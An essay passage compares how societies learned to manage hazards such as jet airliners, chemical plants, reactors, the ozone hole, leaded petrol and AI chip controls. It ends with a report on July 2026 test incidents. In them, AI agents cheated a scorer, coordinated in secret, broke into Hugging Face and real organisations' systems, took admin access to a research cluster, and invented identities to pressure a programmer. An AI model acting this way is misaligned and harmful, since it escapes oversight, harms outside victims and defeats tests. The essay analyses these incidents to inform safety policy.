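If mirror bacteria turn out to be impossible to make, the warning will have prevented nothing. But it has required little sacrifice, and scientists did not wait for an accident. That is better than the record on smallpox or influenza, where warnings did not prevent the failures that followed. Restraint will be harder if someone finds a profitable use for mirror bacteria, as people already have for advanced AI.

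## Industrial hazards and learning from disasters

Most technologies became safe only after accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators find out why, manufacturers and governments change the design or the rules, and that kind of crash becomes rarer. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that a society that forbids anything that might go wrong loses the experience that would make it safer. Gates's example of the car also relies on learning from accidents.

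Suppose a new technology has a yearly chance p of a disaster, and the reforms after each disaster remove a share r of the remaining danger. After n disasters, the yearly chance is

p × (1 − r)^n

If the reforms after each disaster remove a fifth of the remaining danger, ten disasters reduce it by almost 90 per cent. But trial and error does nothing to prevent the first disaster, so it works only if people can survive that one.

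### How flying became safe

In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline modified its other Comets and put them back into service, and about two weeks later another one broke up. British investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as repeated flights would, until the metal tore. They found that the cause was metal fatigue, and designers in other countries used the results too.

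The industry has repeated this process for seventy years. MIT News' *Study* describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who measured the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a commercial flight:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
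| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade, and by the end it was 39 times lower than at the start.

Several institutions probably contributed. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't make the rules, so it can criticise the agency that does, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Courts can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits, which makes it easier to look for causes without assigning blame.

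Airlines and crews also report accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that collects these reports and shares the lessons with everyone. Crews who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties, and NASA has no power to punish them.

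Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince regulators that the aircraft is safe. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft must usually be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Liability also gives airlines a financial motive to prevent accidents, because they owe compensation for passengers killed, up to a fixed limit, even when they were not at fault.

Barnett suggests that regulators, training and better equipment helped, but the study did not test this. Differences between countries provide useful evidence. Airlines around the world buy much the same jets, yet in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Older aircraft and poorer airports explain some of this gap, but the full gap is hard to explain without differences in training and supervision.

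Many people also died as commercial jets became safer. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 998 million departures since 1959 and 645 fatal accidents, which killed 30,434 people on board. It reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between the last two decades. These are a manufacturer's figures, and they exclude the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 people on board, because an international group had classed its cause as undetermined. Including it would raise the last decade's fatal accidents from 31 to 32 and the deaths on board by more than a fifth. It would also be the first fatal accident listed for Boeing's own 787.

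The aviation industry can still fail to learn from a crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, people in the industry regarded 2017 as the safest year ever, with four deaths aboard commercial jets. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, because software relying on a single faulty sensor kept pushing the nose down. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the crash it estimated that the fault could cause about fifteen more crashes over the life of the fleet, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded the MAX only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157 people.

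### Chemical plants and reactors

The chemical and nuclear industries have fewer large accidents to learn from, and each can harm far more people than a plane crash. Five of them led to important reforms:

| Accident | Deaths | Reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso, Italy, 1976: a cloud containing dioxin escapes from a chemical plant | None at the time | A European law of 1982 requires dangerous plants to assess risks and plan for emergencies |
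| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979: a reactor core partly melts | None known | Better training for operators, and an industry body whose members inspect one another |
| Bhopal, India, 1984: toxic gas escapes from a pesticide plant | At least 3,800, and over 15,000 by some estimates | New environmental law in India, and an American law that makes companies disclose dangerous chemicals |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986: a reactor explodes | About 30 within months, and perhaps 4,000 later from cancer | Changes to reactors of the same type, and a treaty on reporting accidents to other countries |
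| Fukushima, Japan, 2011: a tsunami cuts off power and three cores melt | One that Japan attributes to radiation, and over 2,000 linked to the evacuation | An independent regulator, and stricter rules on tsunamis and power failures |

The reforms were real, but someone had received a warning before each of these accidents. Plants making the same chemical as the Seveso plant had released dioxin in West Germany in 1953, the Netherlands in 1963 and England in 1968. Union Carbide's own engineers listed serious hazards at the Bhopal plant in 1982.

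The warning before Three Mile Island was the most precise. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. That reactor survived because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to warn operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The accident there later inspired Perrow's normal-accident theory.

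At Chernobyl, pushing in the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Engineers had measured this effect at a similar plant in Lithuania in 1983, but Chernobyl's operating instructions did not mention it. In 2008, the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, which it had prepared for a tsunami of about six metres. It ordered further study instead of ordering a higher wall.

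In *Introduction*, an essay for a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists issue on near misses, the editor Dan Drollette writes that only luck kept a storage pool at Fukushima from boiling dry and its used fuel from catching fire, which could have released more radiation than the three melted cores. The main worry was the pool at reactor 4, which held an unusually large amount of hot fuel. Water leaked into it from the flooded space above the reactor, which workers had meant to drain before the tsunami, but their maintenance was behind schedule. That month the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst case for the prime minister in which people might have had to leave Tokyo. The delay was luck by Pelopidas's definition, because nobody had intended it as a safety measure.

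Chemical disasters have also recurred. Explosions of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed more than 500 people at Oppau in Germany in 1921, nearly 600 at Texas City in 1947, 31 in Toulouse in 2001 and more than 200 in Beirut in 2020. Workers at Oppau routinely loosened their fertiliser mixture with dynamite because people believed it could not explode. Chemists knew of the danger long before the explosions in Toulouse and Beirut. But thousands of warehouses and ports handle the chemical, and the officials in Beirut who left 2,750 tonnes of it in a warehouse for six years answered to no regulator comparable to aviation's. Knowing the cause of a disaster evidently does not prevent another unless someone makes every owner act on that knowledge.

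It is harder to tell whether the nuclear power industry has learned from its accidents. The industry has not repeated Chernobyl, and most of the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type have closed. But severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to show a steady fall in their rate like the one Barnett showed for flying.

### The hole in the ozone layer

Ozone-destroying chemicals are the best example of people managing a global hazard. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1971 James Lovelock and colleagues found that almost the entire amount ever produced of the two most common CFCs was still in the air, according to *The Antarctic ozone hole* in Physics Today. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that sunlight would eventually break these gases apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which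 destroys ozone.

Industry fought the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* quotes the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, calling it "a load of rubbish". The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. But international talks had no real urgency until 1985, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*. That year, British scientists reported that more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

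Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) explains that chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally locked up in harmless compounds. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, ice particles form, and reactions on their surfaces convert the chlorine into a form that sunlight breaks apart in spring. Ozone destruction then depends on two chlorine-containing molecules meeting, so its rate rises with the square of their concentration. With about six times the natural amount of chlorine in the air, ozone loss was 36 times as fast (6 × 6). A danger that had grown gradually for decades therefore became severe within a few years.

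Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. It first required rich countries to halve their production of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a ban. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who explained the hole, told the Bulletin that without action an ozone hole would have covered nearly the whole planet by 2050.

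The treaty worked. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this to unusual winds. At the chemical levels of 2000, the hole would have been roughly 10 to 20 per cent larger. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since 1992, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend.

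Even this treaty has a loophole for banned substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026), a study in Nature Communications, puts the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and estimates that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by six to eleven years. Solomon calls the exemption "a bug in the system" in MIT's *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, scientists can measure how well countries are complying. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

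Luck mattered too. According to the book that includes Crutzen's account, chemists had already studied the ozone layer because of plans for supersonic aircraft, and British scientists had been measuring Antarctic ozone for many years. The worst damage also happened where hardly anyone lives. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and in his 1995 Nobel lecture Crutzen argued that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Companies chose chlorine without considering the ozone layer, since nobody knew there was a danger. The institutions that later wrote the Montreal Protocol deserve credit for using the time they had, but they had that time because industry happened to use chlorine.

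### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who developed CFCs, had earlier found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. The failure that followed was much slower. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The company suspended sales, but in 1926 a government committee found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, though it recommended further research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next forty years.

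In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, nearly a century after workers making the lead additive died in New Jersey.

Leaded petrol did enormous harm in total, but the harm to each person was small and looked like ordinary variation, so no investigator could show that it had lowered a particular child's intelligence by a few points. The companies that sold it also had the most influence over the evidence. Humanity survived leaded petrol easily, so its survival doesn't show whether people managed the hazard well.

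### When people can learn from failure

Trial and error works when five conditions hold:

- The damage is bounded. The people who died at Bhopal learned nothing from it, but other people could.
- The harm is prompt and visible. A plane crash is both, whereas damage from lead was neither.
- Someone can trace the cause. Investigators could test a Comet's cabin until it tore, and chemists could measure chlorine over Antarctica.
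- There is time to respond before the harm becomes unbearable. With bromine, there might not have been.
- Someone can impose the remedy on everyone who could cause the harm. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX, but nobody had comparable power over ammonium nitrate.

The conditions can partly make up for one another. CFCs could have done worldwide damage, but the damage came slowly enough for scientists to understand it in time. The other conditions can't compensate for unbounded damage, however, because visibility and legal power don't help if the first failure kills everyone. An all-out nuclear war might meet those other conditions only in that its survivors would know what had happened.

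Aviation safety and the protection of the ozone layer are better evidence that dangerous technologies can be managed than the absence of nuclear war, because researchers can count crashes, compare countries and measure gases in the air. They show that institutions can make a dangerous technology much safer, even when powerful companies object. But they support this only for hazards that leave time to learn. If the first disaster could be too severe to recover from, people would have to learn from theory, as Molina and Rowland did, or from near misses. Aviation's confidential reporting shows that people can learn from near misses when someone collects the reports, protects those who make them and passes on the lessons. Davis-Besse and the first MAX crash show that even a clear warning can fail to prevent the next accident.

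## Chips, model weights and the spread of AI

If the first accident with a technology might be too severe to learn from, governments can try to limit who builds it. They did this with nuclear weapons by controlling bomb material, and several proposals would do the same with AI by controlling compute, the hardware and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

### What chips have in common with bomb material

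Developers train a leading AI model by running many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and very few companies can supply those chips. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues against treating AI like nuclear weapons, but it describes a very narrow supply chain. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design, while the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023. Chips are therefore a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that controlling it could mean controlling the technology.

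Inspectors could also count chips, and the work chips do can be measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Large datacentres are hard to hide because they draw so much power and give off so much heat. An agreement would need few members at first, since Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds.

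Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, because nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in few places. This is slightly wrong about nuclear technology, because the scarce input was processing plants rather than uranium ore, and Pakistan copied those plants in little more than a decade. China has invested heavily in making its own advanced chips. Ansari cites one assessment that China is years or even decades away from self-sufficiency, and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Chip factories may therefore be at least as hard to copy as enrichment plants, although the lead they give is temporary in both cases.

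### How inspectors could check an agreement

Suppose governments agreed that nobody would start a training run above a certain size without approval. Checking this might involve six steps:

1. Registry. Each advanced chip gets an identity number at the factory, and owners report sales and moves, much as nuclear plants account for uranium.
2. Location checks. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.
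3. A search for undeclared sites. Analysts look for unexplained electricity use and for heat in infrared images.
4. Inspection. Inspectors visit datacentres and compare the chips there with the registry.
5. Measurement of use. A counter on each chip records how many operations it has done. Developers could also save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can rerun a short stretch and see whether the results match.
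6. Enforcement. Each chip needs a new digital licence from time to time, and slows down or stops without one.

Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms for readiness. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of experts.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to datacentres | Usable now | They take a lot of staff and can't be continuous |
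| Power and heat monitoring | Usable now to find large sites | It can't tell AI training from climate modelling |
| Cloud companies' records of chip use | Usable now | They leave out chips that developers own themselves |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Smuggled chips drop out of it |
| Location checks | Near-term | A determined owner might fake the replies |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Needs research | Nobody has a working prototype |
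| Rerunning parts of a training run | Needs research | No proven method works at full scale |
| Licences with an off-switch | Needs research | Importing countries would resent the power it gives chip-making ones |
| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative | Nobody has a prototype |

The monitoring methods that are ready now mostly show where AI chips are, and methods for showing what the chips are doing still need research. Location is most of what inspectors need to know about nuclear material, because plutonium has to be taken out of its container to make a bomb, but a chip can train a dangerous model without being moved. Software can recognise AI training from a datacentre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

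Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies started in 2026, the chips would be in place between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks chip production might stay concentrated enough for governments to require such features until sometime between 2032 and 2036. If it stayed that concentrated only until 2032 and the chips weren't in place until 2034, they would be two years too late.

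The chips would not have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing this to thousands, one at a time, would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage on some of them. IAEA seals work on the same principle. A hidden flaw added at the factory is more worrying because it would affect every chip in the production run.

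In 2023, Baker was cautiously optimistic about verification. He compared the likely obstacles with ones that governments had overcome in nuclear arms control. Countries may not want to reveal where their datacentres are, but nearly all of them told inspectors where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. He also calculated that inspections would probably cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, if the rules covered only AI development that needs large amounts of compute.

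Baker is optimistic on two conditions. Engineers must find an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing the software and data on them, and governments must start early with a limited system that they can extend. The best nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. This is sensible advice, but inspectors under one of those weaker systems missed Iraq's bomb programme, and inspectors of AI chips would probably miss something too if their system were built the same way. Baker also considered only whether inspectors could check an agreement, not whether governments would sign one.

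### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Experts disagree about how well the controls have worked. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind whom Ansari cites, considers them mostly successful and the leakage fairly small. Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips as a sign that even tight controls are hard to enforce.

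In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is a small share of Nvidia's sales, but it exceeds the 100,000 chips that Colossus started with when it opened in 2024 as one of the largest AI datacentres in the world. Nuclear inspections would not count as a success if inspectors lost track of a similar share of the world's plutonium. Unlike plutonium, chips give off no radiation, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector, and smugglers can hide them among ordinary electronics.

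Chinese companies also had legal ways to get good chips. Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly circumventing the controls, presumably meaning that it designed chips to fall just below the limits. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American ones, on 2,048 of these chips. A year later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chips are a huge business with mostly harmless customers, so a government that restricts them always has a reason to relent, and a stronger one than it would have with enriched uranium.

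Controls can also speed up what they are meant to prevent. In one model that Ansari describes, very strict export controls push a rival to develop its own chips sooner, while very loose ones are easy to evade. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that controls delay the spread of AI rather than stop it. Fissile material controls had about the same effect on countries that were determined to get the bomb, though in several cases the delay was long enough for them to change their minds.

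### Falling costs and copied weights

The difficulty of making a bomb has fallen slowly since 1945. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly, because developers keep finding better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a model needs an amount C of compute today, an equally good one needs

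C × (1/2)^(t/8)

after t months. After four years, that is one sixty-fourth of the original amount. Chips also get cheaper, and at the rate Ferguson suggests, the same money buys eight to 16 times as much compute after four years. Together these trends would cut the cost of a model by a factor of roughly 500 to 1,000, so that one costing a billion dollars now would cost one or two million. With the slowest figure for each trend, it would still cost only about $12 million.

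These trends may not continue, and a small group would need skilled people and good data as well as chips. But the trends point to a limit on chip controls. The leading developers use the savings to train larger models, so frontier models still need huge datacentres, while many more people become able to match what those developers achieved a few years ago. Over time, a fixed threshold such as the EU's 10^25 operations covers fewer of the models that can do a given kind of harm. The threshold also misses ways of improving a model with little compute after its main training. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

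Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some companies publish their weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had put the gap at about a year. Such estimates depend on the choice of tests, and the gap changes with every major release. It may also be longer for some dangerous skills, since Anthropic expected others to need six to 18 months to match its Mythos model. All these delays are much shorter than the decade or more that Pakistan lost to a shortage of bomb material.

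Hackers or disloyal employees can still steal model weights that a company keeps secret. The files for the largest models run to terabytes, which makes a theft somewhat easier to notice, but the company cannot get every copy back. Models with published weights usually come with safeguards, but Klyman and Piliero note that anyone with a copy can remove them cheaply by fine-tuning.

Developers may also learn to train large models without a large datacentre. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on computers spread across several continents. One group's computers needed to exchange results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the training hard to detect from network traffic. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. Someone could also split a job between cloud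 companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have been split to look like 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. The cloud companies would have to compare their records to notice this.

### Private companies and public weapons

Only governments have ever owned nuclear weapons. Private contractors help make American warheads, but they can't sell them to anyone except the government. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder finds it absurd that governments allow companies to develop a technology whose makers compare it to nuclear weapons. He cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear material. Daalder exaggerates when he describes AI as almost entirely unregulated, since the EU can now fine developers.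 But no government controls AI models nearly as tightly as it controls warheads.

Companies build nearly all the important AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced two. Horowitz and Kahn point out that these companies have an incentive to make their models widely available, because that is how they earn money. Governments have no such incentive to give the public nuclear weapons.

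A model can be widely used while its developer keeps control of the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it can check who its customers are, refuse some requests and cut people off. It gives up those powers when it publishes the weights. Rules on publishing weights would therefore interfere with business much less than rules on selling access, except for companies that compete by giving their models away.

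The decision to release a model may also rest with very few people. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The comparison is imperfect because a released model does harm only when other people later misuse it, and a company's board or investors can object. But voters elect the president and have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international bodies. That seems right for the United States in particular, because its export controls don't restrain the American companies that have the best models.

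### The case against the nuclear model

Besides the lack of a scarce input, Horowitz and Kahn object that AI becomes useful by degrees. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude weapon changes how others treat that country. With AI, it isn't obvious where a treaty should draw the line, and slightly older models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt existing bodies, such as those that regulate medicines and aviation, than spend effort on an "IAEA for AI".

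Horowitz and Kahn's argument is persuasive about AI in general, but less so about the few largest training runs, which proposals like Belfield's mainly address. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, though they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously can accept most of their argument and still want inspectors in the biggest datacentres.

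Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, but think it will be nearly impossible to stop a finished model from spreading. Civilian nuclear power also does not need the steps most useful for making a bomb, whereas a model that helps chemists design a medicine may help someone else make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to agree on how states use AI. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres but not the number of ships, and a similar agreement could require governments to give notice of AI accidents or large training runs. They also want companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before releasing them.

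The other example is less encouraging. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks, and within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Promises about behaviour also restrain only the people who make them, so they might discourage a government with a reputation to protect but would do little to stop a gang that has downloaded a model.

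A Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, doubts that the nuclear system worked as well as its admirers think. It attributes much of the restraint to superpower pressure and the cost of a bomb, and notes that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got one anyway. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian account of the essay, emphasises that AI models, unlike bomb material, can be copied, transferred and adapted. This makes such exceptions more troubling for AI. India's bomb did not give one to anyone else, but if one country or company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can copy it. A system that stopped most countries but not four of them would then have failed completely.

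The essay also argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. This helps explain why governments keep relaxing chip controls, but the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think restricting who has AI is the wrong aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. People have to reorganise their work around a new technology before it has much effect, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The slow pace gives institutions time to adjust, as they did with earlier technologies.

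Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is brittle, because it can fail as soon as one capable model gets out, and that it concentrates power in the few companies allowed to have one. They prefer resilience, which means reducing harm by strengthening society's defences instead of restricting who has the technology. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud if the request is the same for both, but a filter can catch the fraud when it reaches its target. Defenders can also use AI to find the flaws in their software before criminals do.

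The argument that AI is a normal technology is a much better version of the one Gates made in 2023 with his examples of cars and computers. It also makes humanity's survival of nuclear weapons largely irrelevant, because if AI is a normal technology, the evidence that people can manage it comes from aviation and electricity, where they could learn from accidents.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, even in fields such as medicine, and often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. A hospital's caution does little to slow adoption if its doctors are already consulting a chatbot. Slow adoption elsewhere would also not prevent the decisive events in *AI 2027*, which happen inside one company, where AI speeds up the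 development of better AI.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Later in 2025, members of both wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a very general and capable kind, which they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their main dispute is therefore whether strong AGI will arrive soon, which the histories of electricity and the bomb cannot settle.

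Resilience works best against attacks that happen often and do limited damage each time, such as fraud and most hacking, because defenders learn from each one. It works much less well against an engineered pathogen, where one successful attack might be catastrophic. Restrictions and resilience also help each other. If restrictions keep a model like Mythos out of criminals' hands for another year, software companies have another year to repair the flaws it can find, though the restrictions achieve much less if nobody uses that time to prepare.

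### What chip controls could cover

Chip controls would be most useful for limiting the development of models more capable than any that exist. Training such models still takes large datacentres, which inspectors can find with existing methods. Ansari warns that this could change within a decade if developers learn to train leading models over the ordinary internet. Governments could also require counters and off-switches in new chips, but only while a small number of companies make the chips, which may last until between 2032 and 2036. Limits on new models would require the United States and China to restrain their own companies, and neither has offered to do so.

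Chip controls could also delay smaller groups from training a model as good as today's best, but probably only for a few years, given how fast costs fall. Controls can do almost nothing to stop someone from getting weights that a company has published or lost, but they can limit how many copies that person runs. One copy on a few chips may be enough to advise someone who is trying to make a pathogen, and chip controls will not prevent that. Running 100,000 copies at once to attack computer networks would take a datacentre, whether the copies were working for a criminal gang or acting on their own.

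## AI systems that act on their own

Controls on chips and model weights mainly restrict people who want a dangerous AI model. Nuclear controls also restrict people, because a bomb has no aims of its own. It does nothing until someone gives an order, doesn't look for ways around its safety switches, and has no part in designing the next bomb.

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction. It chooses the steps itself, and these may include bypassing a safeguard. It may also help build its successor, and developers already use AI models to grade other models during training. Critics of the argument from survival therefore object that even a perfect record with nuclear weapons would show only that people can manage a technology that does nothing until they use it.

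### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

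The agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test, but the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got it.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

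The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real computers. The first two victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents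 rings true*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found such behaviour much more often. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. One agent invented identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the programmer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

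Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about one in twelve. Differences between the tests probably explain more of this gap than differences between the models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and some of its instructions misled agents into concluding that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

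### What the earlier protections assumed

Most of the protections that may have prevented a nuclear disaster relied on something that is not true of AI agents.

| Protection | What it assumed | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who can refuse | Nothing happens without that person's consent | Fails once an agent is running unsupervised |
| Separate sensors | The danger doesn't interfere with the alarm | Fails if agents can reach the monitoring system |
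| Strong and weak links | Fires and crashes don't look for gaps | Fails |
| Fear of retaliation | The attacker has something to lose | Fails for agents, but can work on their owners |
| Scarce material | Nobody can copy it | Fails for model weights, partly holds for chips |

Arkhipov in 1962 and Petrov in 1983 could interrupt events because those events depended on them. Some of the July agents refused too, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out. But B-59 needed the consent of all three officers to fire, whereas the attack on Hugging Face needed only some willing agents. If three officers must all agree, and each would agree one time in ten, they fire one time in a thousand. If 1,200 agents can each act alone, and each refuses 999 times out of 1,000, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

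1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

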